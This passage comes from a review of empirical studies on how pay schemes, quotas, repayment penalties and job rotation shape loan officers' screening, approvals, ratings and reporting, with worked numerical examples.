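More seriously, the bank changed several things at once. It cut the officers' fixed pay, rewarded them for volume and speed, and asked them to look for customers. Officers may also have taken the new scheme as a hint that management wanted looser standards. The pilot can't separate these influences, so its results don't show what a small commission would do if duties and salaries stayed the same.

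The timing of approvals in the 2014 version suggests that the bonus itself influenced officers' decisions. Officers in the bonus group approved more applications in the second half of the month, when an additional loan tended to earn them more. Approvals were 2.7 points higher than in the first half, and the resulting loans were 0.3 points more likely to default. The fixed-salary group showed no such cycle. A general instruction to lend more would not explain this increase later in the month.

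The studies are less reliable on which officers responded most. They agree that officers with longer tenure approved more loans under the bonus, perhaps because they worried less about their careers. But Agarwal and Wang found higher default rates among female officers' loans, while Agarwal and Ben-David found higher rates among male officers' loans. The studies also disagree on whether loans that took longer to review were safer. These findings all come from one bank in one region, so the later papers are not independent replications of the earlier ones.

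### How a moderate bonus can improve screening

Volume pay does not necessarily make officers careless. *Motivating Loan Officers*, Agarwal and Wang's 2008 paper on the same pilot, presents a model in which a modest bonus gives officers a reason to investigate applicants, but a large one removes that reason. Officers in the model hold back because a default damages their careers.

Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of being a good risk. Good risks repay 95% of the time, and bad risks always default. The officer treats a default as a loss of 100. The officer's expected loss is therefore 5 from approving a known good risk, 100 from approving a known bad risk, and 33.5 from approving the applicant without finding out which kind they are. The next table shows how much the officer would give up to find out.

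| Bonus per loan | What the officer does without investigating | What the investigation is worth to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Declines | 10.5 |
| 40 | Approves | 18 |
| 80 | Approves | 6 |
| 100 or more | Approves | 0 |

With a bonus of 20, the officer will approve only proven good risks. The officer has to investigate to earn the bonus, so a somewhat larger bonus makes investigating more worthwhile. Once the bonus exceeds 33.5, the officer approves anyone who has not turned out to be a bad risk. Investigating can then only cost the officer a bonus, although it still protects the officer's career. As the bonus rises further, that protection matters less relative to the bonus, and at 100 the officer would approve even a proven bad risk.

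The bank can start losing money well before the officer stops caring about the truth. Raising the bonus from 20 to 40 makes the investigation worth more, but an officer who is too busy to investigate now approves a loan they would have declined before.

All of this assumes that the bank can't check what the officer has found. If the bank can check, and approves low-scoring applicants only with proof that they are good risks, a larger bonus always strengthens the officer's incentive to look for that proof. Volume pay is therefore less dangerous when overrides rest on documents, such as an invoice for new equipment, than when they rest on an officer's impression. This assumes the documents are genuine, but officers on volume pay may falsify them or the data they enter.

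To test the idea, Agarwal and Wang sorted loans into fifths by how much of the officer's rating the recorded facts could not explain. Under the bonus, loans in the fifth with the largest unexplained part were 2.36 times as likely to be approved as those in the fifth with the smallest, and about three times as likely to default. This fits the model, but the measure is crude because an unexplained rating may reflect a mistake or an exaggeration as well as soft information.

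### Quotas and the end of the month

Many lenders set monthly targets, so how much a loan is worth to the officer depends on the date. Suppose an officer earns a reward for making ten loans by the 31st. If the officer has made nine by the 30th, the next loan secures the whole reward. An applicant the officer would have declined on the 5th may now look acceptable.

Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers’ decisions*, studied the daily output of mortgage officers at a US commercial bank that checked at the end of each month whether they had met a minimum quota. Output rose sharply toward the end of the month. Officers processed applications faster and also approved some marginal ones. The mortgages they made on the last working day of the month were more likely to become delinquent.

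The delinquencies suggest that some of the additional loans went to weaker borrowers, or that officers overlooked something in their haste. The surge alone would not show that lending got worse, because officers could also cause one by putting off their paperwork until the deadline, without making any bad loans.

Even a far-sighted manager will lower standards to meet a quota. Cao, Fisman and colleagues (2018), in *Target Setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending*, show this with a model of a manager who receives one application in each of two periods and must make at least one loan. The manager can see each applicant's chance of repaying, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and must decide on the first application before the second arrives. Let $R$ be the amount a borrower owes for each unit of money lent. Without a quota, the manager lends when the chance of repayment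 exceeds $1/R$. With the quota, the cut-off in the first period is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{R}\left(1-\frac{1}{2R}\right)$$

At an interest rate of 10% ($R = 1.1$), the quota lowers the first-period cut-off from 0.91 to 0.50. The manager accepts a weak borrower early because the next one might be worse, and the manager would have to accept that one anyway. If the manager declines the first applicant, the second-period cut-off falls to zero. Standards are lowest at the deadline, but the quota also lowers them earlier, so comparing late loans with earlier ones will understate the quota's total effect.

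Cao and colleagues studied two large Chinese banks. A partly privatized bank supplied daily loan balances for about 200 cities between 2006 and 2010, and a state-owned bank supplied records of more than 300,000 business loans from 1998 to 2010. Branch managers made the lending decisions, so the findings concern targets for the people who run a branch as well as those who assess its loans.

The partly privatized bank gave the researchers one example of its formula for evaluating managers. Total lending carried 32% of the total weight (80% of a category worth 40%), and bad loans carried 6% (10% of a category worth 60%). The formula had no explicit monthly quota. The evidence for such quotas comes from the Chinese financial press and the banking regulator, which warned banks in September 2009 against lending at the end of the month to reach targets.

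In the last five days of the month, a branch of the state-owned bank was 65% more likely to make a loan on a given day than in the middle of the month. The loans were 15% larger, and total daily lending was about 95% higher. The dip in lending at the start of the next month was far too small to suggest that managers had only brought loans forward. Month-end loans were 2.1 percentage points more likely to turn bad, an increase of 16%. Because the bank would have made some of those loans anyway, Cao and colleagues estimate that the additional ones were 26% more likely to turn bad.

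Regulation is another possible explanation. Chinese banks had to keep their loans below 75% of deposits, and until 2011 the regulator checked the ratio only at the end of the month. A new loan often sits in the borrower's account for a few days and counts as a deposit, so lending late in the month could make the reported ratio lower than lending the same amount earlier. That would affect when managers lend, but it gives them no obvious reason to choose worse borrowers.

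Later work on the state-owned bank changes the interpretation. In *SOEs and Soft Incentive Constraints in State Bank Lending*, Cao, Fisman and colleagues (2021) found that month-end lending rose for both private firms and state-owned enterprises, but loan quality fell only for the state-owned ones. Managers kept lending to state firms that had already defaulted, especially at month-end. According to SCCEI's *Why Do China's Banks Lend to Failing SOEs?*, a Stanford brief on the published article, month-end loans to state firms defaulted at three times the rate of those to other firms.

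A deadline therefore does not lower the quality of every loan made near it. At this bank, managers under pressure appear to have found enough sound private borrowers, and the damage came from a group of weak borrowers who were always available. A lender that records overrides could look for a similar pattern by comparing each officer's low-side overrides in the last days of the month with those at mid-month, and checking whether the late ones go to a particular kind of applicant.

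### A volume bonus that late payments can cancel

Bonuses for volume have not always led to worse loans. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, by Behr, Drexler and colleagues, studied 271 officers at an international lender to individuals and small businesses between 1996 and 2004. The officers found their own borrowers, decided on applications, pursued late payments and had full authority over their loans. The study does not compare their decisions with a model's recommendations.

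The lender divided its loans into six categories by size and type of borrower. In each category, an officer earned a monthly bonus in proportion to lending volume. If more than 3% of the officer's loans in that category, by value, were at least 30 days late, the officer lost that category's bonus for the month. Bonuses could reach 150% of the fixed salary, and Behr and colleagues estimate that they averaged between 75% and 95% of it.

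Most officers handled several loan categories, so the researchers could compare the same officer across categories in the same month. For example, an officer might have 1% of consumer loans in arrears, which left the consumer bonus safe, and 2% of small-business loans in arrears, which put the small-business bonus at risk. This comparison controls for many differences between officers, such as talent or problems at home that month.

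Officers whose bonus was at risk monitored existing borrowers in that category more closely and made more and larger loans. There was weaker evidence that they screened applicants more carefully, and the abstract of the published article, *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019), mentions only searching for borrowers and monitoring them. The effects were stronger in the second half of the month. The contract had no significant effect on loan performance overall, and the researchers concluded that it increased lending while maintaining quality.

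The officers could protect a bonus by collecting late loans or by making new ones. Suppose an officer has €200,000 of loans in a category and €6,400 of it, or 3.2%, is late, so the officer loses the bonus. If the officer persuades a borrower with a late €500 loan to catch up, the share falls to 2.95%. If the officer instead lends another €15,000, the share falls to 2.98% because the total is larger. Either step restores the bonus, but only collecting the late loan recovers any money. A new loan can't be 30 days late in the month when the officer makes it, so its quality doesn't affect that month's bonus.

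This makes the stable loan quality more surprising than it would be if the officers had only chased late payments. One likely reason is that an officer at the lender in Behr and colleagues' study could lose a later bonus over a careless loan, whereas in the US pilot the default of an individual loan had no direct effect on the bonus. The lender in Behr and colleagues' study also counted actual late payments, while the US bank graded underwriting. Its officers stayed responsible for collecting from the people they had approved.

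The penalty still had gaps. Once an officer had passed 3%, further late payments in the same category did not reduce the bonus further that month. When a loan was 60 days late, a special unit removed it from the officer's portfolio, so a default could affect the bonus only briefly.

The comparison is also limited because an officer's arrears depend partly on how carefully that officer lent in the past, so categories at risk differ from safe ones to begin with. Behr and colleagues tried to correct for this by using, among other things, the performance of other officers in the same category to isolate the part of the risk that the officer had not caused. Finding no significant effect on loan performance also can't rule out a small deterioration like the one at the US bank, where there was about one additional default for every hundred loans.

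## Pay for repayment and penalties for default

At the lender that Behr and colleagues studied, late payments could cancel an officer's volume bonus. A lender can also pay officers for repayment itself and charge them for each default. Cole and colleagues tested this with 206 loan officers from several Indian banks, who judged real past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The researchers assigned the contracts at random, which the bank in the US volume-pay pilot did not do. The officers had no machine recommendation, so the experiment measures discretionary credit decisions, not overrides.

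### Six files in an hour

The researchers obtained 676 loan files from a large Indian lender. The applicants were self-employed and wanted unsecured loans of 150,000 to 500,000 rupees, and many had never applied for a formal loan. A loan counted as bad if the borrower had missed at least two monthly payments and remained 60 or more days overdue.

Each session lasted about an hour and covered six files: four good loans, one bad loan and one application that the lender had turned down. The researchers chose this mix to match what 30 loan officers reported from their own work, and the participating officers did not know it. Officers could take part in up to 15 sessions, with a contract drawn at random for each.

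For each file, the officer could open sections such as the income statement, the report of a visit to the business and, for about two thirds of applicants, a credit bureau report. The officer then rated the applicant's credit risk and approved or declined the loan. In about half of the sessions, only the basic details were free, and each further section cost 3 rupees. Officers in these sessions received 108 rupees, enough to open six sections in each of the six files, and kept whatever they did not spend.

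The baseline was a low-powered contract that paid officers 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining a loan. The high-powered contract paid 50 rupees for a repaid loan, deducted 100 for a default, and paid nothing for declining. The origination bonus paid 20 rupees for every approved loan, whether or not it was repaid, and nothing for declining. The median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at work, and the researchers set the contracts to pay roughly one and a half times that per session, plus 100 rupees for attending.

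### Which mistakes the officers made

This table gives the averages for sessions with immediate pay and no endowment. The profit figures leave out applications the lender had turned down, whose outcomes are unknown.

| | Low-powered | High-powered | Origination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans approved | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Turned-down applications approved | 49% | 52% | 71% |
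| Profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |
| Profit per file | $530 | $576 | $555 |

Even people with a median of ten years in banking found it hard to spot bad loans. Under the low-powered contract, they approved 72% of the loans that went bad and 78% of the good loans.

The high-powered contract seems to have reduced approvals of bad loans, but the size of the effect is uncertain. After adjusting for officers' age, rank and experience, Cole and colleagues estimate that it cut approvals of bad loans by 11 percentage points and total approvals by 3.6 points. When they instead compared each officer with the same officer under other contracts, and adjusted for the particular file, the reduction in bad loans shrank to 6.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only about 2,700 of the 14,675 decisions in their tables concerned bad loans, so both estimates have a standard error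 of about 6 points, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to around 20 points.

Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or 2% to 3% of the median loan. This is the relevant measure for a lender short of money to lend. For a lender short of applicants, profit per file is more relevant because it also counts the earnings lost when a cautious officer refuses a good borrower. Profit per file rose by $85 to $115, but the higher estimate was only marginally significant and the lower one was not significant.

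Officers made the correct decision on 64% of files under both the low-powered and the high-powered contract, and on 65% under the origination bonus. Approving every file unread would have been correct 67% of the time, since four of every six files were good. The penalty helped by changing which mistakes officers made, because making a bad loan costs far more than rejecting a good one. A lender that scores its officers' overrides by the share that turn out right would miss this improvement.

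Under the origination bonus, total approvals rose by about 8 points, with nearly the same estimate from both methods. Officers approved more of both the good and the bad applicants. The extra approvals had no detectable effect on profit across all sessions, but in the sessions where information cost money, profit per approved loan was $166 lower than under the low-powered contract. These loans carried interest of 15% to 30% a year, so the profit on a good loan approved under the bonus could offset part of the loss on a bad one. It would offset less for a lender with thinner margins.

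The closest thing to a low-side override in the experiment is an officer's approval of an application that the lender had turned down. Officers approved about half of these applications under the low-powered contract and 71% under the origination bonus. But they did not know about the earlier refusals, so they were not deliberately going against a recommendation.

Officers on the high-powered contract also avoided files that divided their colleagues. Cole and colleagues measured disagreement about each file using ratings from more than 100 officers. The loans that officers approved under the high-powered contract had drawn less disagreement than those they approved under the low-powered one. This caution was reasonable, because disputed files defaulted more often. However, an officer's judgment could also add most to a model's score when a file is unusual. A penalty for default could therefore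 discourage some good low-side overrides along with the bad ones.

### What officers would pay to know more

When information was free, officers on the high-powered contract opened about 0.4 more sections per file than those on the low-powered contract, on an average of about five. When each section cost 3 rupees, officers on the high-powered contract spent an average of 3.2 rupees per file, or about one section per file. Those on the low-powered contract spent 2.0 rupees, or about two sections for every three files.

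Cole and colleagues' adjusted estimates of the increase range from 0.8 to 1.2. One of their tables gives these figures as money spent, which fits both the price of opening a section and their separate count of sections opened. Another table labels the same figures as numbers of sections, which would make the effect three times as large.

Even the origination bonus did not detectably reduce effort, perhaps because of career concerns. Officers from private banks, where promotion is likely to depend more on merit, normally spent about 1.5 rupees more per file than officers from public banks. This difference disappeared under the origination bonus. Older officers, who have less of their career ahead of them, also looked at less of each file.

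The researchers also gave some of the officers personality tests. Overconfident officers read less under every contract, but personality traits did not consistently predict how officers responded to a change of contract. Five of the 20 combinations of trait and contract showed statistically significant effects, where chance alone would produce about one. These results give a lender little basis for matching contracts to personalities.

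### Three months' delay

In some sessions where information cost money, officers waited 90 days to receive any of their earnings. The next table compares each version of the contracts with the low-powered contract paid immediately.

| Contract | Spending on information per file | Approvals | Profit per approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered, deferred | −0.25 rupees | +2.5 points | −$144 |
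| High-powered, immediate | +0.79 rupees | −6.0 points | +$40 |
| High-powered, deferred | +0.03 rupees | −1.7 points | −$60 |
| Origination bonus, immediate | −0.16 rupees | +9.3 points | −$166 |
| Origination bonus, deferred | −0.39 rupees | +9.0 points | −$55 |

Delaying payment eliminated almost all of the extra spending on information under the high-powered contract, and that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the delay made lending less careful or less profitable is weaker. These results are roughly what the threshold model predicts when a lender delays every payment equally.

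Deferring the origination bonus may have made it less harmful. Officers approved about as many loans as before, but the loss of profit per approved loan fell from $166 to $55. This difference is marginally statistically significant. One possible reason for it is that officers give a bonus three months away less weight against their professional pride.

The experiment could measure the drawbacks of delaying pay but not the main benefit, because the researchers knew from the start how the loans had turned out. More than 90% of defaults on this lender's loans came within the first five months, so a real bank would have to wait about five months before it could pay loan officers for repayment with much confidence.

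No bank could therefore offer the immediate high-powered contract that produced the extra effort. Comparing the two deferred contracts is more realistic. In the table, deferred high-powered pay raised spending on information by an estimated 0.28 rupees per file over deferred low-powered pay, about a third of the increase under immediate pay. Cole and colleagues do not report whether the 0.28-rupee difference is statistically significant.

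It is also unclear why a delay of only three months had such a large effect. Inflation over three months can hardly explain it. The officers may have been impatient or short of cash, or they may have doubted that researchers they barely knew would pay them. A bank's own employees might trust a promised bonus more.

### A penalty the officer could pay

In an ordinary high-powered session, an officer's penalties could exceed the rewards, but the officer could not end up owing money. In 163 sessions, Cole and colleagues removed this protection by giving the officer 200 rupees upfront that the officer could lose. This resembles a clawback, since the officer already holds the money when a loan turns out to be bad.

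The endowment made little difference. Compared with the low-powered group, high-powered officers spent 1.26 rupees more per file on information with the endowment and 0.79 rupees more without it. Their approval rate was 7.4 points lower with the endowment and 6.0 points lower without it. Profit per approved loan was about $10 higher with the endowment than without it. None of these differences between the two high-powered groups was statistically significant. The clearest effect, which was unexpected, was that officers with the endowment approved loans that their colleagues had rated slightly worse on average.

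The small effects are less surprising given how rarely the protection mattered. An officer who approved all six files would have broken even, earning 200 rupees on the four good loans and losing 200 on the two weak ones. Penalties exceeded rewards mainly when an officer approved both weak files and declined a good one. If officers' decisions on different files were independent, the average approval rates imply that this happened in about a quarter of sessions.

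Bank officers are much better protected than this in their ordinary work. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how they would behave if they bore a larger share of the loss. It also settled all pay and penalties within the hour, whereas officers may discount a real clawback that comes months after the decision.

### Safer ratings for the same applicants

Officers also rated each applicant on 15 criteria, for a total between 0 and 100. Their pay did not depend on the rating, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would never review it. Even so, officers on the origination bonus gave ratings about 0.15 standard deviations (roughly two points out of 100) higher than officers on the low-powered contract.

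Cole and colleagues present this distortion as a main finding in the abstract of their published article, but the evidence for it is fragile. They report inflation of up to 0.3 standard deviations in the introduction, but the largest estimate in their tables is 0.16. When they compared each officer's ratings under different contracts and adjusted for the loan file, the difference nearly disappeared.

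If the inflation is real, it has several possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Officers on the origination bonus may have searched less and so found fewer problems, although they did not search detectably less. They may have feared that approving an applicant they had rated poorly would hurt their reputation, although they had been told that the staff would not look at the ratings. Cole and colleagues also suggest wishful thinking, in which an officer who wants to approve a loan comes to believe that it is safe.

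The remedy depends on whether officers know their ratings are too high. A reviewer who compares ratings with the evidence in the file could catch an officer who knowingly inflates them. But an officer who sincerely believes the applicant is safe may write a persuasive justification, and a threat to punish dishonesty would have no effect. Either way, a lender should not use officers' own ratings to judge their overrides, because the pay contract that encourages bad approvals could also inflate those ratings.

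### What the laboratory left out

Cole and colleagues chose a type of loan for which sales agents gather the information and the loan officer never meets the applicant. This let them isolate how officers read a file, but it excluded soft information. The results therefore don't show whether a penalty for default would lead officers to visit a business or call its suppliers, or whether officers would conceal what they learned.

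The stakes were also small, and no bank gained or lost money on the decisions. An officer at work might be more careful because a default could harm their career, or less careful because of a heavy workload. Officers showed no sign of improving from one session to the next, so inexperience with the task probably doesn't explain their poor results.

The biggest limitation of the findings is that the officers saw no machine recommendation. Cole, Kanz and Klapper's slides on the experiments, *Rewarding Calculated Risk Taking*, describe small-business lending as a market that often has no credit bureau data and no compelling scoring models. Where a good model exists, an officer who faces a penalty for default can take the easier option of following it instead of reading the file. The penalty might then reduce overrides without making officers better informed. The July 2024 change in how the Zhejiang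 lender evaluated its officers comes closer to testing this, because those officers saw an AI model's recommendation.

### When the measure stops too early

Pay for repayment also depends on how long the lender keeps counting defaults. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender that served people with poor credit. Its average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of more than 600%. Loan officers received a salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months.

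The officers received no machine recommendation. The lender set a minimum credit score and fixed the terms of each loan, and officers had complete discretion to approve or reject first-time applicants above the minimum. The study therefore concerns discretionary decisions, as the experiment in India does, but it involved real borrowers and the officers' ordinary pay.

Most of the lender's profit came after the period the bonus covered. Borrowers in good standing could top up their loan after a month, and many borrowed again over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. A borrower who fell behind early could still become a good customer, but the officer who approved the loan would already have lost some of the bonus.

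Dobbie and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $\pi$ be the long-run profit the officer expects from an applicant, and let $\beta_g$ be how strongly that profit is reflected in early repayment for the applicant's group $g$. The officer earns $b$ for each unit of the early result, and approving a loan costs the officer $t$ in effort or reputation. The officer approves when

$$b\,\beta_g\,\pi \ge t, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \pi \ge \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}$$

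Suppose that $t$ is £10, and that each pound of long-run profit is worth 5 pence to the officer when it comes from applicants in one group and 2.5 pence when it comes from applicants in another. The officer will approve applicants in the first group who are worth at least £200 to the lender, but only those worth at least £400 in the second. This happens even if the officer has no prejudice and judges every applicant accurately.

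To test this, the researchers needed to know how profitable the borderline applicants in each group were. They estimated this by comparing officers, since the lender assigned applicants to them by blind rotation. Suppose one officer lends to 60 of every 100 applicants and a more lenient colleague lends to 70. If the colleague's 100 applicants bring in £3,000 more, the ten extra borrowers are worth £300 each on average. This assumes that the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one approved.

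Across 45,507 applications and 254 officers, borderline immigrant applicants brought in about £767 each, compared with £197 for those born in Britain. Borderline older applicants brought in about £688, and younger ones £340. There was no significant difference between men and women. The lender could have earned more by approving more of the immigrant and older applicants its officers were turning away.

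The groups looked much more alike on early default, the measure that affected officers' pay. Borderline immigrants were 2.5 percentage points less likely to default on the first loan than borderline applicants born in Britain, and older applicants were 14.4 points less likely than younger ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that officers were unbiased when judged by the measure in their contract. That conclusion is too strong for older applicants. The standard error was about 10 points, so the estimate can't rule out a difference of 14 points, which would suggest that officers were too strict with older applicants even on early default.

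A comparison with machine learning supports this explanation. The researchers trained one algorithm to predict early default and another to predict long-run profit, then asked what would have happened if each had been used to choose which of the most lenient officers' borrowers to reject. A somewhat stricter group of officers rejected 8.5 percentage points more of their applicants than the most lenient group did. The table shows the effect of those extra rejections, and the estimated effect of using each algorithm or the lender's credit score to select the same number of borrowers to reject.

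| Who chose the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter officers | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Algorithm trained on the outcome in question | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| The lender's credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The officers reduced defaults about half as much as the algorithm did and far more than the credit score did. But their choices lowered profit, and rejecting applicants at random would have cost less. More experienced officers were slightly better at avoiding early default and worse at choosing profitable customers, as one would expect if they had learned what their bonus rewarded.

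The researchers did not compare this pay contract with another, so the effect of pay can only be inferred from the pattern of decisions. They also measured revenue without subtracting the direct cost of serving each borrower, though they consider the differences between groups too large for such costs to explain. A customer who keeps topping up a loan at 600% is profitable for the lender but may not be better off.

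A lender could make the same mistake with a model. If it trains the model on early default, the model will recommend rejecting some applicants who would be profitable over two years. An officer who overrides the model to approve them will help the lender, but those overrides will look poor in a six-month review. The lender should therefore judge overrides over the same period in which it earns its money.

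A longer measurement period would bring back the problem of deferred pay. At the British lender, 62% of officers left within six months, so few would have stayed to collect a bonus based on two years of profit. Paying officers immediately according to a model's forecast of long-run profit would avoid the delay, but it would mostly reward them for agreeing with the forecast. An officer who correctly approved someone because of facts the model did not have would earn nothing extra.

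### A repayment bonus in the field

Repayment-based pay can also draw officers away from work that the bonus does not reward. Giné, Mansuri and Shrestha (2018), in *Mission and the Bottom Line*, report a field experiment at the National Rural Support Program, a Pakistani non-profit that makes small loans to poor households and organizes those households into community groups. Its field assistants screened applicants, usually at the applicant's home, and pursued late payments. They also helped set up the groups and attended their meetings. The assistants had no machine recommendation to override.

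The experiment included all 162 field assistants active in March 2005. The researchers assigned bonuses at random to 35 local units, so that everyone under the same managers had the same scheme. Some assistants could earn a credit bonus for making and recovering loans. Others could earn a social bonus for forming new groups, holding regular meetings and increasing members' savings. A control group received no bonus.

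The credit bonus improved the lending results it rewarded, but the quality of the community groups declined. The social bonus strengthened the groups without harming lending results. Among assistants who worked alone, the social bonus improved lending results as much as the credit bonus did, but among those who worked in teams, it made both lending and social results worse, and teamwork declined.

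The 2018 version attributes the difference between the bonuses to spillovers between the two kinds of work. Before the experiment, more than 90% of the assistants said that activities such as regular meetings made members more creditworthy. But strict collection could discourage borrowers in arrears from attending meetings. The published article, *Mission and the Bottom Line* (2022), is less definite, and says that assistants' concern for others could also explain the results.

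This kind of conflict could not arise in the Indian experiment, where officers only judged files. Most bank officers also do other work, some of which produces the soft information that makes an override worthwhile. An officer who visits a shop every few months without trying to sell a loan may notice a decline in trade long before it appears in the accounts. If the lender pays only for loans and repayments, the officer may stop making those visits, and will then have less to add to the model's recommendation when the owner next applies for a loan.

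## Rotation of loan officers between borrowers

After two years of dealing with a firm, a loan officer often knows more about it than anyone else at the bank. If the firm runs into trouble, head office relies on that officer to report it, even though the report may reflect badly on the officer if they recommended the loans. Rotating officers between borrowers or branches brings in a second officer who can report the trouble.

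The main studies of rotation and departing officers examine officers' discretionary lending decisions and ratings of borrowers, not overrides of a machine recommendation.

### How a successor changes what an officer reports

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, model an officer who sets up a loan and then watches the borrower for signs of trouble. The bank learns about the officer's skill from both tasks. Trouble suggests that the officer lent badly, but noticing it suggests that the officer is observant. If the bank learns more about skill from the lending than from the watching, an officer who cares about promotion will not report the trouble.

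A newly assigned officer has no such reason to hide a borrower's problems. The successor did not make the loan, so reporting a problem shows only that they are observant, while waiting is risky because the bank may later hold them responsible too. The first officer can foresee this, and is better off reporting a problem that will come out anyway than appearing to have both lent badly and missed the signs.

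For example, suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out sound 80% of the time, and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a borrower is in trouble, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time, and an unskilled one 25%. The table shows the probability the bank would assign to the first officer being skilled if it expects officers to report whatever they find.

| What the bank hears | Chance that the first officer is skilled |
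|---|---|
| The officer reports trouble | 43% |
| The officer reports nothing, and the bank does not rotate officers | 52% |
| The officer reports nothing, but a successor reports trouble | 8% |
| The officer reports nothing, and neither does a successor | 62% |

Without rotation, an officer who has found trouble protects their reputation by saying nothing. With rotation, the successor has an even chance of noticing the trouble, so an officer who stays silent ends up with an average reputation of 35%, which is lower than if they had reported it. A successor who reports the trouble raises their reputation from 50% to 75%.

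The officer still has a reason to delay reporting bad news, because a struggling borrower may recover before the handover and the bank would then never find out about the trouble. The model therefore predicts that reports become less honest in the middle of a relationship and more honest near its end. It also assumes that an officer who reports bad news can prove it. The threat of exposure would be much weaker if a successor could only offer a contrary opinion.

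### Three years at a bank in Argentina

Hertzberg and colleagues tested these predictions at a multinational bank in Argentina, whose policy recommended that an officer manage a borrower for no more than three years. They collected records on 1,248 small and medium-sized firms and 100 officers. The officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and each month rated its risk from 1 (safest) to 3, with 4 and 5 reserved for firms in default or foreclosure. The rating could reflect soft information, such as how trustworthy the firm's managers seemed.

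A computer produced a second rating from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. The rating measured risk but included no recommendation on whether to lend, so the study can't identify overrides.

The researchers also had to determine whether a rating changed because of the firm or because of the officer. The median firm borrowed from seven banks, and Argentina's public credit registry recorded how each bank rated it. If a firm's finances deteriorated, the other banks should have lowered their ratings too. If only one bank's rating changed, and the change coincided with that bank's handover date, it probably came from the officer.

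The bank applied its rule loosely. The chance that a borrower would change officers was below 5% a month for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15% a month as the three-year mark approached. Of the relationships that lasted 33 months, 58% ended within the next three months.

At the end of the first year of a relationship, a firm rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months than one rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, the difference had disappeared, so the officer's choice between 1 and 2 did not help predict default beyond what the other banks' ratings already showed. By the end of the third year, the difference was 28 points.

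The ratings also became more optimistic than those of other banks over the first two years. In the third year, officers lowered firms' ratings by an average of 12% of a standard deviation. The average change was small, but officers mainly downgraded firms that later defaulted.

Officers who ended up keeping their borrowers had changed their ratings in the same way as those who lost them, which suggests that the prospect of a handover was enough to change the ratings. The finding also rules out the explanation that the new officers caused the defaults through their own mistakes and the old officers had merely predicted this.

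The computer rating's ability to predict default showed no such pattern. Because gathering the data for that rating required regular contact with the firm, Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that officers had the information all along and withheld it. This is plausible but not certain, since an officer could collect a firm's accounts every month without asking the owner awkward questions until a successor was due.

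The study's timing is another reason for caution. No relationship in the data reached the three-year mark until around the end of 2000, so the improved ratings were predicting defaults during Argentina's financial crisis. The comparisons with other banks, and with firms in the same industry in the same month, remove much of this problem. But only 284 relationships had lasted 33 months by the end of 2001, a small number for separating the effect of a handover from that of an unusual year.

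The bank appears to have acted on the officers' reports. In the last year before an expected handover, it lent less to firms whose ratings had worsened. Earlier in the relationship, the link between ratings and lending was too weak to detect. Between five and two quarters before the handover, average lending also grew by about half relative to the same firms' borrowing elsewhere. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this growth to better information, because a bank that can recognize its good borrowers can lend them more.

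The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. By four quarters before the handover, when the ratings were least informative, more than half of the growth had already happened. The abstract of the published version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), mentions that lending became more sensitive to officers' reports but does not mention a rise in lending.

### What it cost to be found out

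The bank paid officers a fixed wage and a discretionary year-end bonus, which tended to rise with the revenue from their borrowers. It did not reward them for accurate ratings. Hertzberg and colleagues therefore looked for the penalty in officers' careers. They measured each officer's reputation by the size of the portfolio the bank later gave them.

An officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before an expected handover went on to manage about 13% fewer firms. If the successor downgraded the firm in the six months after the handover, the previous officer went on to manage about 28% fewer. Measured by the value of loans, the reductions were about 17% and 49%, respectively. Successors who reported bad news at the start of an assignment suffered no detectable loss.

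The working paper gives two figures for this difference. Its introduction puts the career damage from exposure at two to four times that from self-reporting, which fits the estimates that adjust for the riskiness of the officer's borrowers and for handovers without a downgrade. A later passage puts it at four to five times, which fits the estimates without those adjustments. The published abstract confirms that exposure was worse for an officer's career but gives no multiple.

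The penalty for self-reporting may partly reflect the bank's practice of often transferring firms in default to a specialist. The median officer managed only ten firms, so losing one downgraded firm would shrink that officer's portfolio by a tenth. Such transfers can't explain the penalty for being exposed in the typical case, because the firm had already left the first officer's portfolio. A more serious difficulty is that the problems officers failed to report may have been worse than the ones they reported, so the bank might have been punishing them for the size of the problem as well as for not reporting it.

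Successors also rarely exposed problems that their predecessors had hidden. Officers downgraded firms about ten times as often in the six months before an expected handover as in the six months after one. The theory predicts this pattern if the threat of exposure works, because officers then reveal most problems before the handover and leave few for their successors to find.

Rotation had less influence on older officers. Those in the oldest quarter, aged over 38, did not mark down their borrowers as the three-year point approached, and neither kind of downgrade significantly affected their later portfolios. They had less to lose because the bank had already formed its opinion of them. Colleagues may also be least likely to question these officers' assessments, in which case rotation would have the least effect on the officers for whom the bank most needs it.

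### Crop loans that outlasted the officer

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found that rotation harmed lending at a public-sector bank in India. They studied about 43,800 crop loans from 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. Each branch had one loan officer, the branch manager, who met every borrower and could approve these loans without asking a superior. The median loan was 30,000 rupees (about $450), due in a single payment after one year.

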